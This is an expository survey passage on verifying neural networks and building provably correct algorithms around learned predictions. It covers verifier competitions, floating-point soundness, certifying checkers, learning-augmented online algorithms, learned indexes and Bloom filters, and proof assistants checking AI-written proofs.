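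Verifiers have since become much faster. In *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) report results on the same ten properties, with the first four now applied to all 45 networks. There were 186 problems, each with a time limit of 116 seconds. Three tools solved all of them, proving 139 and finding violations in the other 47. Property 1 holds for all 45 networks. Reluplex ran out of time on property 7, but the winning tool found a violation in 0.37 seconds.

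These ten properties are far from a full specification. Property 3, for instance, covers only distances between 1,500 and 1,800 feet, with both aircraft flying at more than 950 feet per second. Two aircraft approaching head-on at those speeds pass through this range in about 0.15 seconds. Requiring the networks to agree with the table would be more complete, although Katz and colleagues note that the networks sometimes do better than the table because their outputs vary smoothly between its entries.

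Each proof also concerns a single piece of advice. None shows that an aircraft following the advice throughout an encounter will avoid a collision, since that also depends on how both aircraft move. Katz and colleagues leave this for future work and suggest combining Reluplex with an existing method that analyses the table for safe regions.

### What verifiers can handle in 2026

The competition that Ladner and colleagues report has run every year since 2020. In 2026 its main track had 3,373 problems. The winner, α,β-CROWN, solved 3,164 of them, producing 1,982 proofs and finding 1,182 violations. It combines linear bound propagation with branch-and-bound on a graphics processor. The table shows its results on five groups of problems.

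| Networks | Weights per network | Problems solved |
|---|---|---|
| Aircraft collision avoidance | 13,000 | 186 of 186 |
| Database lookups, query-size estimates and video streaming | 33,000 to 37 million | 194 of 194 |
| Power-grid planning | 4,000 to 680,000 | 68 of 69 |
| A large image classifier, VGGNet-16 | 138 million | 18 of 18 |
| Small vision transformers | 68,000 to 76,000 | 123 of 200 |

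A network's size is a poor guide to how hard it is to verify. Some of the VGGNet-16 problems allow only a single pixel to change, so most of the network's ReLUs can vary only a little. The vision transformers are much smaller, but attention multiplies and divides quantities that all depend on the input, so linear bounds fit it less well. The transformer benchmark also excludes images that a basic method could already verify.

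The database and power-grid problems are the closest to classical algorithms. A learned database index predicts where a record is stored, and the property limits how far the prediction can be from the true position. The power-grid networks predict solutions to an optimisation problem, and the property limits how badly a prediction can violate the constraints, such as the maximum load on a line. The verifier can check this without the best solution. These proofs cover only demand levels close to a chosen one.

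A verifier is itself a program, so it can have bugs. One group of 100 problems tests for them using networks built from 3-SAT problems with known answers. Four tools got all 100 right, but one simple tool got 14 wrong. Across the competition's main track, the organisers recorded 94 wrong answers or faulty counterexamples from the fourth-placed tool, one from the winner, and none from the runner-up, Vibecheck, which solved 3,108 problems. Vibecheck's developers created it in two months with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent.

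For most problems nobody knows the right answer in advance, so the competition accepts a claimed proof unless another tool finds a valid counterexample. On the vision transformers, the tool that came tenth overall claimed proofs for all 200 problems, 77 more than the winner. The designers had removed most images with easily found counterexamples, so the competition provides little evidence on whether those extra proofs are correct. Ladner and colleagues say a long-term goal is to require verifiers to output proofs that a separate program could check.

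### Real numbers and rounded numbers

Most of these methods treat the network as a formula on exact real numbers, but a computer rounds the result of almost every operation, and the rounding depends on the order of the operations. In double precision, for example, (2⁵³ + 1) − 2⁵³ gives 0, because 2⁵³ + 1 rounds back to 2⁵³. The same sum rearranged as (2⁵³ − 2⁵³) + 1 gives 1.

Rounding inside the verifier can produce a wrong result about the formula. Reluplex used floating-point arithmetic, which rounds, so Katz and colleagues state that they do not guarantee its results. They reported that 35 of 36 networks violate property 2. In the 2026 results, only 34 of these networks violate it, and at least five tools proved the property for each of the other two. The two reports conflict on one network, and rounding may be the cause.

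Even a correct proof about the formula may not apply to the running program. Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025) demonstrated this in *No Soundness in the Real World*. They took a network that recognises handwritten digits and added a unit that computes 2²⁴ + 1 − 2²⁴. The result is 1 in double precision but 0 in single precision, which stores fewer digits. Further units used this result to switch the network between right and wrong answers. One version was right on 98.11% of test images in double precision and 0.11% in single precision.

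Szász and colleagues then tested ten verifier set-ups on 100 images, and none reliably detected the hidden behaviour. Verifiers that worked in double precision, for example, missed faults that appeared only in single precision.

Other versions of the network behaved differently depending on the order in which the software added numbers. On a graphics processor, one version was right on 0.11% of images when it processed them one at a time and on 98.11% when it processed them in batches of ten. All ten verifier set-ups detected this version. Six of them missed a second version, which misbehaved in one of the eight environments tested. All ten missed a third, which misbehaves only under an unusual order of addition that none of the eight environments used.

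Szász and colleagues sabotaged these networks, so the experiments don't suggest that ordinary training produces such units. In a normal network, rounding errors are usually small. For the one-ReLU example with inputs between 0 and 1, single precision adds an error of less than a millionth, so a proven error limit of 0.01 becomes 0.010001 for the program. It is harder to prove such a limit for a large network under every order of operations that the software might use. Szász and colleagues suspect that finding the worst order is itself NP-hard.

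Verification is easier if engineers fix the order of operations and the precision. Szász and colleagues prove that interval arithmetic gives correct bounds on a program's output if it uses the same order of operations and rounding rules as the program. They also point to fixed-point arithmetic, which stores every number with the same number of decimal or binary places and makes rounding errors easier to bound.

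The 2026 competition changed its rules because of rounding. Earlier contests accepted a counterexample if it came within a small tolerance of violating the property, so one tool could prove a property while another received credit for a counterexample to it. Now the input must satisfy its constraints exactly, and the organisers run the network on it in one fixed version of the software. If the output falls short of a violation by at most 0.0001, the tool still gets its points, but the result no longer counts against another tool's proof. The rule makes the scoring repeatable, but a property proved for real numbers can still be false for the software's rounded outputs.

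*Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution* (2026) adapts proofs based on the Lipschitz constant, the limit on how quickly a function's output can change. Such a proof checks whether the top-scoring label's lead is larger than the most it could shrink for nearby inputs. Rounding can affect both numbers, so the proof may not hold in practice when the lead is very small.

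### Proofs that use an explanation of the weights

The methods so far treat a network as a list of constraints and don't use any explanation of why it works. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) investigated whether such an explanation can shorten a proof. They trained 151 one-layer transformers, each with a single attention head, to find the largest of four whole numbers between 0 and 63.

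There are 64⁴ possible inputs, or about 16.8 million, so a computer can run a network on all of them. This proof by exhaustion takes about 2⁴⁷ operations per network. On average, a network was right on 99.92% of inputs and wrong on about 13,000.

Gross and colleagues examined the weights and found that the networks give more attention to larger numbers, almost regardless of their order, and copy the number that receives the most. Each increase of 1 in a number raises its attention score by about 1.236, which multiplies its attention weight by e^1.236, or about 3.4. If the two largest numbers are 63 and 62, the network gives 63 about 3.4 times the attention weight of 62.

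A shorter proof uses part of this explanation. It separates the network into the part that sets the attention, the part that copies, and a direct connection that bypasses both. Because order hardly matters, the proof can assume the worst order instead of checking each one. It then needs to cover only sequences with at most three different numbers (the largest, the last and one other), which gives roughly 64³, or about 262,000, combinations. Other proofs use more of the explanation and are shorter still.

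| Proof | Operations | Average accuracy proved |
|---|---|---|
| Run the network on every input | about 140 trillion | 99.92% |
| Check sequences with at most three different numbers | about 34 million | 95.31% |
| Use more of the explanation | about 2 million | 70.2% |

The second proof uses only about two operations per possible input, far fewer than running the network on each one. The difference would be greater for longer inputs. For 20 numbers there are 64²⁰ possible inputs, or about 10³⁶, too many for any computer to check, while the number of operations in the second proof grows only with the square of the input's length. But the accuracy it could prove for 20 numbers might be lower.

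The shorter proofs establish lower accuracies because the explanation is incomplete. The weights also contain small irregularities that look like noise, and a proof must allow for the most harmful combination that has not been ruled out. If ten parts of a network can each shift a score by up to 0.1, the shifts may nearly cancel in practice, but without a proof of this, the bound must allow for a total shift of 1. Gross and colleagues identify this build-up as a main obstacle, and some of their shortest proofs guarantee an accuracy of almost zero. Larger networks have more parts whose irregularities can add up.

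These are all bounds on average accuracy over inputs chosen uniformly at random. A proved accuracy of 95.31% allows nearly 800,000 wrong answers and doesn't identify which inputs they might be on. Only a bound of 100% would be a worst-case guarantee for this task. Papazov and colleagues do prove worst-case guarantees, but for extracted controllers that omit the network's irregularities.

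## What can a classical algorithm guarantee when it uses a network's output?

A classical algorithm can use a network's output and still be provably correct if it is designed to work whatever the network returns. It might check the network's answer, use the network's forecast to guide a decision, or search near a predicted position. The proof covers every possible output, so engineers don't have to prove anything about the network's weights, and the guarantee would hold even for an untrained network. A bad network can still waste time, memory or money, and designs differ in how much they limit each kind of waste.

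### Checking the answer

A certifying algorithm returns a certificate with its answer, and a separate checker uses the certificate to confirm that this particular answer is right. *A Framework for the Verification of Certifying Computations* (Alkassar, Böhme and colleagues, 2013) illustrates this with greatest common divisors. Suppose a program returns 6 for the numbers 30 and 42, with the certificate 3 and −2. The checker confirms that 6 divides both numbers and that 3 · 30 − 2 · 42 = 6. Any number that divides both 30 and 42 also divides 3 · 30 − 2 · 42, so no common divisor is larger than 6. This argument doesn't depend on how the program found the answer, so the answer could have come from a neural network.

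For shortest routes, the distances can serve as their own certificate if every edge length is above zero. Let d(v) be the claimed distance from the source to node v, and suppose for now that the source can reach every node. The claimed distances are all correct if they meet three conditions:

- The source has distance 0.
- No edge can shorten a distance, so d(u) + ℓ(u, v) is at least d(v) for every edge u→v.
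- Every node v except the source has an incoming edge that attains its value, so d(u) + ℓ(u, v) = d(v) for some edge u→v.

The second condition rules out distances that are too high. The claimed distance is 0 at the source, and along each edge of the true shortest route to v it rises by at most the edge's length. The claimed distance at v is therefore at most the length of that route, which is the true distance.

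The third condition rules out distances that are too low. From v, we can step back along an edge to a node u where d(u) plus the edge length equals d(v), then do the same from u, and so on. Each step lowers the claimed distance because every edge length is above zero, so the path never visits a node twice and must end. It can end only at the source, where the distance is 0. The edge lengths along this path add up to d(v), so the true distance can't be greater than d(v).

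The checker needs only one pass over the edges. For each edge u→v, it computes d(u) + ℓ(u, v). It rejects the answer if this sum is less than d(v), and marks v if the two are equal. After the last edge, it rejects the answer if any node other than the source is unmarked.

On the four-node graph from the Bellman–Ford example, the correct distances for a, b and c are 3, 1 and 4. The table shows how the checker treats that answer and two wrong ones.

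| Edge | Correct answer, c = 4 | Wrong answer, c = 5 | Wrong answer, c = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| s→a, length 4 | offers 4, above 3 | offers 4, above 3 | offers 4, above 3 |
| s→b, length 1 | offers 1, marks b | offers 1, marks b | offers 1, marks b |
| b→a, length 2 | offers 3, marks a | offers 3, marks a | offers 3, marks a |
| a→c, length 1 | offers 4, marks c | offers 4, below 5 | offers 4, above 3 |
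| b→c, length 5 | offers 6, above 4 | not needed | offers 6, above 3 |
| Result | Accept | Reject, because an edge shortens c | Reject, because c has no mark |

The same test works for graphs with unreachable nodes if it allows a distance of infinity and doesn't require a mark for those nodes. If a network wrongly assigns infinity to a reachable node, some edge on the route to that node leads from a finite distance to an infinite one, and the second condition fails for that edge.

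Graphs with edges of length zero need a longer certificate. Suppose nodes x and y have edges of length 0 in both directions, and the only other edge is one of length 5 from the source to x. Both nodes are at distance 5, but the claim that both are at distance 2 also meets all three conditions, because each node gets its distance from the other. Alkassar and colleagues therefore also require the certificate to include the number of edges on the route to each node. This number must rise by exactly one along the edge that gives a node its distance, so the nodes in a loop can't all get their distances from each other.

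Networks that output decimal numbers seldom get a value exactly right. The network described earlier, with the multiplier of 0.99, gives node a the distance 2.99 instead of 3, so the checker would reject its answer even though its predecessors are all correct. A checker that ignores the network's distances would accept the answer. It follows the predecessors back to the source, adds up the edge lengths exactly, and then tests whether any edge shortens a distance.

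Certifying algorithms have a good record in ordinary software. The developers of LEDA, a widely used library of graph algorithms, began rewriting all its algorithms as certifying ones around 1995. *Trustworthy Graph Algorithms* (2019) reports that after the rewrite, nobody found an error in any of them for several years, despite heavy use. A wrong output could have gone unnoticed only if the checker had also accepted it.

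Checkers can also have bugs. One LEDA algorithm finds a maximum matching, the largest possible set of edges in which no two share a node. Its certificate is a numbering of the nodes in which every edge either touches a node numbered 1 or joins two nodes with the same number above 1. Any matching can then contain at most one edge for each node numbered 1 plus, for each number above 1, half as many edges as there are nodes with that number, rounded down. In a triangle with every node numbered 2, the limit is one edge, so any single edge is a maximum matching.

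The description of this algorithm and its code takes 15 pages, while the checker fits on one page. Alkassar and colleagues nevertheless found that the checker never tested whether the matching's edges belonged to the graph. They wrote corrected checkers for three problems and proved them correct with proof-checking software. Their shortest-path checker avoids the kind of overflow that broke binary search because it limits edge lengths to 16 bits and adds them using 32 bits.

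### When the checker rejects an answer

After a rejection, the system can run the classical algorithm from scratch. If the network and checker together take time b, the classical algorithm takes time a, and the checker rejects a fraction q of answers, the average time is b + q · a. The network saves time only if b is less than (1 − q) · a.

A network with a high score per node may still fail this test. In the earlier example, a score of 97% meant only 14% of graphs were completely right, so to pass, the network and checker together would have to finish in under 14% of the classical algorithm's time.

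For shortest routes, repairing the network's answer is better than discarding it. Following the network's predecessors gives the length of a real route to each node, or infinity if the predecessors form a loop. These lengths are never too low, so Bellman–Ford can start from them instead of infinity. If the predecessors are all correct, the first pass over the edges changes nothing, which confirms the answer. If the shortest route to each node contains at most j wrong distances, j passes correct them all, since each pass corrects at least the first wrong one on each route. Even with useless predecessors, n − 1 passes are enough for n nodes, as in the ordinary algorithm.

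This guarantees a correct answer and limits the number of passes, but Dijkstra's algorithm is already so fast that there is little time to save. It takes on the order of m + n·log n steps on a graph with n nodes and m edges, and just reading the graph takes m + n. For a million nodes and four million edges, ignoring constant factors, the algorithm takes about 24 million steps and reading the graph takes 5 million. Even a perfect network that took no time to run could make the calculation only about five times faster.

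*Dijkstras algorithm with predictions to solve the single-source many-targets shortest-path problem* (2021) uses a prediction to skip part of the search. The method returns a shortest route and a certificate no matter how bad the prediction is, and its worst-case running time is the same as Dijkstra's.

There is more to gain when the classical algorithm is slower. *Warm-Starting All-Pairs Shortest Paths with Predictions* (2026) finds the distance between every pair of nodes, which takes about n³ steps by the textbook method. The prediction lists, for each pair, a few nodes that would be the shortest detours. The running time is

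O(n^2.83 + η · n)

where η is the number of pairs for which the prediction isn't good enough to compute and certify the distance. With 1,000 nodes, n^2.83 is about a third of n³. There are at most n² pairs, so a useless prediction brings the time back to the order of n³.

### Answers without a short certificate

A checker needs a certificate short enough to read, and many optimisation problems have no known certificate of this kind to prove that a solution is optimal. In the travelling salesman problem, a round trip of 900 kilometres proves that the shortest trip is at most 900 kilometres, but it doesn't prove that no trip is shorter. Nobody knows a type of short certificate that could prove this for every map. If one existed, the complexity classes NP and coNP would be equal, which most researchers doubt.

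The same asymmetry affects 3-SAT, the logic problem that makes network verification hard. An assignment that satisfies every clause is a short certificate. If no such assignment exists, a solver can output a step-by-step proof that there is none, and *A proof system for graph (non)-isomorphism verification* (2021) describes checking such proofs as a success of the certifying approach. But the proof can be far longer than the problem. The paper cites design advice that a checker's running time should ideally grow only in proportion to the size of its input, which includes the certificate.

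Sometimes a short certificate can show that an answer is close to optimal. Suppose a network returns a vertex cover of 12 nodes, all of equal weight, along with 8 edges, no two of which share a node. Any vertex cover must include a different node for each of those edges, so the minimum is at least 8, and 12 is at most 1.5 times the minimum. Networks such as He and Vitercik's have no such bound proved in advance, but a certificate like this would give one for each answer that comes with enough of these edges.

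### Predictions as advice

An online algorithm has to act before it has seen its whole input, so there may be no answer to check until it is too late. Theorists compare its cost with the optimum, the lowest cost possible for someone who knew the future. In algorithms with predictions, the algorithm also receives a forecast, which may come from a neural network and may be wrong.

An algorithm that uses a network's forecast is c-consistent if it costs at most c times the optimum whenever the forecast is right, and r-robust if it costs at most r times the optimum whatever the forecast is. *Improving Online Algorithms via ML Predictions* (Kumar, Purohit and Svitkina, 2024; first published in 2018) works out both numbers for ski rental. A skier can rent skis for 1 a day or buy them for 100, and doesn't know how many days the season will last. The optimum is to buy at the start if the season lasts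 100 days or more, and otherwise to rent every day. Companies face the same choice when they decide whether to rent or buy servers.

Without a forecast, the best fixed rule is to rent for 99 days and buy on day 100. This costs at most 199, or 1.99 times the optimum. Every other buying day has a higher worst-case ratio. The worst case for buying on day k is a season that ends that day, which makes the total cost k − 1 + 100. If k is below 100, the optimum is k and the ratio is 1 + 99/k, which is more than 1.99. If k is above 100, the optimum is 100 and the ratio is at least 2. As the purchase price rises, the best ratio approaches 2, the figure textbooks give.

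A skier who trusts the forecast completely pays the least possible when it is right, but can overpay without limit when it is wrong. If the forecast is 50 days and the season lasts 10,000, a skier who keeps renting would pay 10,000, when the optimum is 100.

Kumar and colleagues add a parameter λ between 0 and 1, where a smaller λ means more trust in the forecast. If the forecast is for at least 100 days, the skier buys on day 100λ. Otherwise, the skier waits until day 100/λ to buy. With λ = 0.5, these are days 50 and 200.

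| Forecast | Purchase | Actual season | Cost | Optimum | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 days or more | Day 50 | 100 days or more | 149 | 100 | 1.49 |
| 100 days or more | Day 50 | 50 days | 149 | 50 | 2.98 |
| Under 100 days | Day 200 | Under 100 days | 1 per day | 1 per day | 1 |
| Under 100 days | Day 200 | 200 days or more | 299 | 100 | 2.99 |

The second and fourth rows show the worst cases for a wrong forecast. If the forecast is for a long season, the skier pays no more than the optimum when the season lasts under 50 days, and pays 149 against an optimum of at least 50 when it lasts 50 to 99 days. If the forecast is for a short season, the cost rises each day until the skier buys on day 200, then stays at 299. The skier pays at most 1.5 times the optimum if the forecast correctly predicts whether the season will last at least 100 days, and at most 3 times the optimum if it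 doesn't.

The general limits are 1 + λ for a right forecast and 1 + 1/λ for any forecast.

| λ | Purchase day after a long or short forecast | Limit if the forecast is right | Limit for any forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 10 or 1,000 | 1.1 | 11 |
| 0.5 | 50 or 200 | 1.5 | 3 |
| 0.8 | 80 or 125 | 1.8 | 2.25 |
| 1 | 100 or 100 | 2 | 2 |

According to a survey by Zhao, Tang and colleagues (2026) in *Learning-Augmented Algorithms*, no fixed rule can improve on one limit without worsening the other when the purchase price is large. The skier also has to choose λ before knowing how good the forecast is. At λ = 0.5, if the forecast is right with probability p, the average ratio is at most 1.5p + 3(1 − p). This bound is below the classical factor of 2 only if p is above two-thirds.

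A small error usually does less harm than these limits suggest. Kumar and colleagues prove that the ratio is also at most

1 + λ + η / ((1 − λ) · optimum)

where η is the error in days. Suppose that λ is 0.5, the forecast is 105 days and the season lasts 95. The formula gives a limit of about 1.71, and the skier actually pays 149 instead of 95, a ratio of 1.57.

Choosing the purchase day at random lowers both limits. At λ = 0.5 and a price of 100, Kumar and colleagues' randomised rule has limits of about 1.27 and 2.61 instead of 1.5 and 3. These limits apply to the cost averaged over the random choice, so a single season can cost more. Kumar and colleagues also corrected the theorem behind these limits, because the 2018 version stated a slightly lower limit than the rule achieves.

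In recent work, the forecast gives a probability for each season length instead of a single number. *Robust and Consistent Ski Rental with Distributional Advice* (2026) reports lower costs under accurate forecasts than rules in the style of Kumar and colleagues, with the same limit on cost when forecasts are wrong. There is still a trade-off between performance under good and bad forecasts. *Ski Rental with Distributional Predictions of Unknown Quality* (2026) measures the extra cost over the best policy for the true probabilities. If b is the purchase price, any algorithm that keeps this extra cost to the order of √b under a perfect forecast can incur an extra cost on the order of b·log b under a bad forecast.

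The same approach works for caches, which are small, fast memories that hold copies of data from a slower memory. When a cache is full, each new item has to replace an old one, and the best one to replace is the item whose next use is furthest in the future. *Beyond Worst-Case Analysis* notes that for any fixed replacement rule, there is a sequence of requests that all miss the cache.

Guard, a method by Zhao and colleagues, protects caching rules that follow predictions of next use against bad predictions. With perfect predictions, it has the fewest possible cache misses. With arbitrary predictions and a cache of k items, its average number of misses is at most 2H + 2 times that minimum, where H = 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/(k − 1). For a cache of 1,000 items, this factor is about 17, compared with about 7.5 for the best randomised rule without predictions. The theorem covers only cache misses, not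 the time the network takes to make its predictions.

### Searching from a predicted position

A network's prediction can speed up search in a sorted list without making the answer wrong. If the network predicts that a value is at position p, the algorithm checks p first and compares the entry there with the value to decide whether to continue left or right. It then checks positions 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on places from p until it reaches or passes the value, and finishes with a binary search between the last two positions checked.

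If the prediction is off by η places, the jumps and the binary search each take about log₂ η comparisons. Ordinary binary search on a billion entries takes up to 30 comparisons.

| Error in the prediction | Comparisons needed, at most |
|---|---|
| 16 places | 9 |
| 1,024 places | 21 |
| 16,384 places | 29 |
| 1 billion places | 61 |

A prediction within about 16,000 places therefore saves comparisons, and the worst possible prediction roughly doubles them. The saving in time is smaller because the network also has to run.

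### Learned indexes

Databases use an index to find a record's position from its key, such as a date or an account number. The usual index is a B-tree, which narrows the search through several levels of sorted keys. *The Case for Learned Index Structures* (Kraska, Beutel and colleagues, 2017) proposed replacing the B-tree with a model that predicts the position.

Their guarantee comes from testing every key, which is possible because an index contains a finite number of known keys. After training, the builder runs the model on each key and stores the largest error in each direction. Suppose the keys 2, 5, 7, 12, 14 and 19 are at positions 1 to 6, and the model divides the key by 3. Its predictions are never more than 0.34 too high or 0.67 too low. For key 14 it predicts 4.67, so the true position must be between 4.33 and 5.34, which leaves only position 5.

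The search can still be slow if the stored error is large. Kraska and colleagues therefore used a hierarchy, in which a small model at the top selects one of thousands of simpler models below. If a simpler model's error is still above a set threshold, the builder can replace that model with a B-tree. On data that no model fits, the whole index essentially becomes a B-tree, which limits the worst-case search time.

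The first version, an ordinary neural network with two layers of 32 units, took about 80,000 nanoseconds per prediction in standard machine-learning software, while a B-tree took about 300 nanoseconds for the whole search. Almost all the delay came from the software rather than the arithmetic. The table compares later versions, written in a faster language, with B-trees on about 200 million keys.

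| Keys | B-tree | Learned index |
|---|---|---|
| Longitudes of places on a map | 265 ns, 13.1 MB | 82 ns, 1.5 MB |
| Times of visits to a university website | 260 ns, 13.0 MB | 144 ns, 1.5 MB |
| Artificial, highly uneven numbers | 263 ns, 12.5 MB | 152 ns, 1.5 MB |

Text keys were harder for learned indexes. With 10 million document names, a lookup took about 1,250 nanoseconds in a B-tree, 1,605 in a learned index, and 1,155 in a learned index with a better search method. In addition, the most successful lower-level models were straight lines, so these gains are only partly evidence for neural networks.

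A later design, the PGM-index, fixes the largest allowed error first, then covers the data with as few straight-line segments as it can while keeping every prediction within that error. Zhao and colleagues state that for n keys and an allowed error of ε places, it needs at most n/(2ε) segments. With 200 million keys and ε = 64, the limit is about 1.6 million segments.

This helps more when the data are more regular. In a simplified version that uses binary search to find the right segment, searching 1.6 million segments takes up to 21 comparisons. Searching the 129 possible positions takes up to 8 more, for a total of 29. Binary search on all 200 million keys takes up to 28, so in the worst case the index saves no comparisons. If 1,000 segments are enough, the total falls to 18.

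*Lower Bounds for the Algorithmic Complexity of Learned Indexes* (2026) proves that a learned index made of K constant or straight-line pieces needs on the order of log(n/K) steps to search n keys on the least favourable data. Such an index must therefore use more pieces as the data grow to keep every search to a fixed number of steps.

Insertions can also make the stored error wrong, because each new key shifts all the later ones by one place. *ALEX* (2019) points out that the original learned index did not support insertions or deletions. ALEX leaves gaps for new keys and adapts well in experiments, but Zhao and colleagues note that no theorem covers its behaviour when the data change.

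*Dynamic Indexing Through Learned Indices with Worst-case Guarantees* (Gæde, van der Hoog and colleagues, 2025) presents a version of the PGM-index in which each insertion or deletion takes time on the order of ε + (log n)² in the worst case. After many deletions, it lists all keys in a range much faster than the earlier updatable version, but its updates are slower. The paper also shows that the original PGM-index can use up to 1.5 times the minimum number of segments, although its inventors claimed it used the minimum. The extra segments make the index larger but do not affect the correctness of its searches.

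An attacker who can add data can remove most of the index's advantage. Sato, Aumüller and Matsui (2026), in *Poisoning Attacks on the PGM-index*, chose keys to be as hard as possible to fit with straight lines. Adding 10% more keys made the index up to 120 times larger. In the example above, going from 1,000 segments to 120,000 would add about 7 comparisons to each search and use far more memory. The worst-case guarantee still holds, but as Sato and colleagues point out, people choose this index because it usually does much better than its worst case.

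Their attacker knows every genuine key and the value of ε, which is more than most real attackers would know. The attack also enlarged other learned indexes, particularly those built from straight lines. However, *Poisoning Learned Index Structures* (2026) cites an earlier study in which some attacks had little effect on ALEX and other indexes, though mostly on small, artificial datasets.

### Learned Bloom filters

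A Bloom filter is a compact way to test whether an item belongs to a set. It has a row of bits, all 0 at the start, and several hash functions, which turn an item into seemingly random positions in the row. To add an item, a program sets the bits at its positions to 1. To test an item, the program checks the bits at its positions and returns yes only if all of them are 1. The filter never misses an item in the set, because nothing changes a 1 back to 0. It sometimes returns yes for an item outside the set, which is called a false positive.

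Kraska and colleagues put a trained classifier in front of such a filter. If the classifier scores an item above a threshold, the system returns yes. Otherwise it checks a backup Bloom filter, which contains every item of the set that the classifier missed. The builder finds these items by running the classifier on the whole set, so the combined system never misses an item either, however poor the classifier is.

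They tested this on 1.7 million addresses of phishing websites, with an overall false-positive rate of 1%. An ordinary Bloom filter needed 2.04 megabytes. When the classifier was allowed a false-positive rate of 0.5%, it missed 55% of the phishing addresses, so the backup filter had to hold only those. Together the two parts used 1.31 megabytes, a saving of 36%. With an overall false-positive rate of 0.1%, the saving was 15%.

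However, the learned filter keeps only half of the usual guarantee. For an ordinary filter, a theorem gives the false-positive rate for any tests chosen in advance. For the learned filter, Kraska and colleagues measured the rate on a sample of genuine addresses, so their figure applies only to addresses of the same kind. The saving also depends on the sample, and was 60% for random genuine addresses but 21% for ones that people could easily mistake for phishing.

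*Optimizing Learned Bloom Filters by Sandwiching* (Mitzenmacher, 2018) improved the design by placing another Bloom filter in front of the classifier. This first filter removes many items that are not in the set before the classifier can wrongly accept them, and the backup filter still catches set members that the classifier misses.

An attacker can exploit the classifier by slightly changing an item that it wrongly accepts, or by copying the features it looks for. The backup filter can't prevent this, because the system checks it only for items that the classifier rejects. In *Adversary Resilient Learned Bloom Filters*, Almashaqbeh, Bishop and Tirmazi (2024) designed two learned Bloom filters that use cryptography and proved limits on how well an attacker can find new false positives. The proofs assume that the attacker has limited computing power and that nobody adds items after the filter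 is built. Almashaqbeh and colleagues also mention that the games company Roblox cut the cost of certain database queries by 25% by using learned Bloom filters.

### What each design protects

| Design | Guaranteed for any network | Depends on the network |
|---|---|---|
| Checker with a classical fallback | The answer | How often the fallback has to run |
| Bellman–Ford started from predicted routes | The answer, in at most n − 1 passes | How many passes it takes |
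| Ski rental with λ = 0.5 | A cost of at most 3 times the optimum | Whether the cost is at most 1.5 times the optimum |
| Search from a predicted position | The answer, in about twice the usual number of comparisons | Whether it saves any comparisons |
| Learned index with stored errors | The position of every stored key | Memory and search time, unless the design also limits these |
| Learned Bloom filter | No missed items | Memory and false positives |

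Zhao and colleagues note that most theorems limiting an algorithm's time and resource use don't count the resources needed to make predictions or retrain the model. They also warn that guarantees for separate components don't automatically give a guarantee for the whole system, since the components may share a processor or rely on the same faulty data. A system with a deadline must also leave enough time to run its fallback, just as a run-time monitor must leave enough time to switch to a trusted controller.

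The guarantees also take the input as given, so they don't cover errors in travel times that a network has estimated from traffic data.

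## Can a network write the algorithm and a proof checker judge it?

A network can also write an ordinary program, along with a proof that the program is correct, before the system goes into use. Separate software checks the proof once. After that, only the program runs, so the network adds nothing to the running time and can't affect any answer.

The proof is checked by a proof assistant, a programming language such as Lean or Rocq (formerly Coq) in which people or AI systems write definitions, theorems and proofs as code. In the interview *When AI Writes the Code, Who Proves It Works?* (Lorica, 2026), Lean's creator, Leo de Moura, explained that users have to trust only Lean's kernel, the part that checks the proof. Users can also export a proof to other checkers, two of which have been proved correct.

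Kleppmann (2025) argues in *Prediction* that language models suit this job because it doesn't matter if they write nonsense. The checker rejects an invalid proof and the model tries again. If each attempt independently succeeds with probability p, the model needs 1/p attempts on average. A model that is right once in 100 attempts therefore needs 100 times as many attempts as a perfect one, but gives the same assurance.

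This argument needs a sound checker, one that never accepts an invalid proof. Suppose that one attempt in 10,000 is a valid proof, and that a faulty checker accepts one in 10,000 of the invalid ones. About half of the proofs it accepts are then invalid. If the theorem is false, every proof it accepts is invalid, and a model that keeps trying will eventually produce one. Lean had a soundness bug in 2026. Running a second checker with different code reduces the risk, because both would have to accept the same invalid proof.

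### From AlphaTensor to an exponent of 9/4

Much of the early work on AI-discovered algorithms concerned matrix multiplication. A matrix is a table of numbers, and multiplying two n-by-n matrices the schoolbook way takes n³ multiplications, because each of the n² entries in the result is a sum of n products. In 1969 Volker Strassen found a way to multiply 2-by-2 matrices with seven multiplications instead of eight. Applying his method to blocks of a larger matrix, then to blocks within those blocks, reduces the total to about n^2.81.

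Such shortcuts are hard to find but easy to check. For example, suppose we need ac, bd and ad + bc, which seems to take four multiplications. Three are enough, because after computing ac and bd we can get the last value from

(a + b)(c + d) − ac − bd

Expanding the brackets gives ac + ad + bc + bd − ac − bd, which is ad + bc. This proves the shortcut for all numbers, whether a person, a network or a random search suggested it.

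In 2022 Google DeepMind's AlphaTensor, a network trained to search for multiplication methods as if playing a game, found a way to multiply 4-by-4 matrices with 47 multiplications, compared with 49 for Strassen's method. It works in arithmetic where 1 + 1 = 0. In DeepMind's later system AlphaEvolve, a language model proposes changes to code and an automatic checker keeps only the schemes that compute the right product. According to *Strassen, minus one*, AlphaEvolve found a 4-by-4 method with 48 multiplications. That method uses complex numbers. A user in the Lean community's chat archive reduced the task of verifying it to checking whether 16 very long polynomials, one for each entry of the result, all simplify to zero.

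| Method | Multiplications for 4-by-4 matrices | Exponent when applied to blocks |
|---|---|---|
| Schoolbook | 64 | 3 |
| Strassen | 49 | 2.807 |
| AlphaEvolve | 48 | 2.792 |
| AlphaTensor, where 1 + 1 = 0 | 47 | 2.777 |

Mathematicians had already reached lower exponents with other methods, about 2.371 by 2024. Many expected further work to eventually bring the exponent down to 2, the lowest possible value because the product matrix has n² entries.

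An AI-generated proof that OpenAI released on November 24, 2026 established that the true exponent of matrix multiplication is 9/4. *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2* (Maier, 2026) describes the two halves of the result. In October, OpenAI had released a proof that methods with exponents arbitrarily close to 9/4 exist for complex numbers. Several researchers then proved this in other ways and extended it to every field, meaning every number system with ordinary addition, subtraction, multiplication and division. The November paper proves that no method has an exponent below 9/4. If one did, it could be used to repeatedly shrink a kind of network that tests whether all the words in a list are different, until the network was smaller than another theorem allows.

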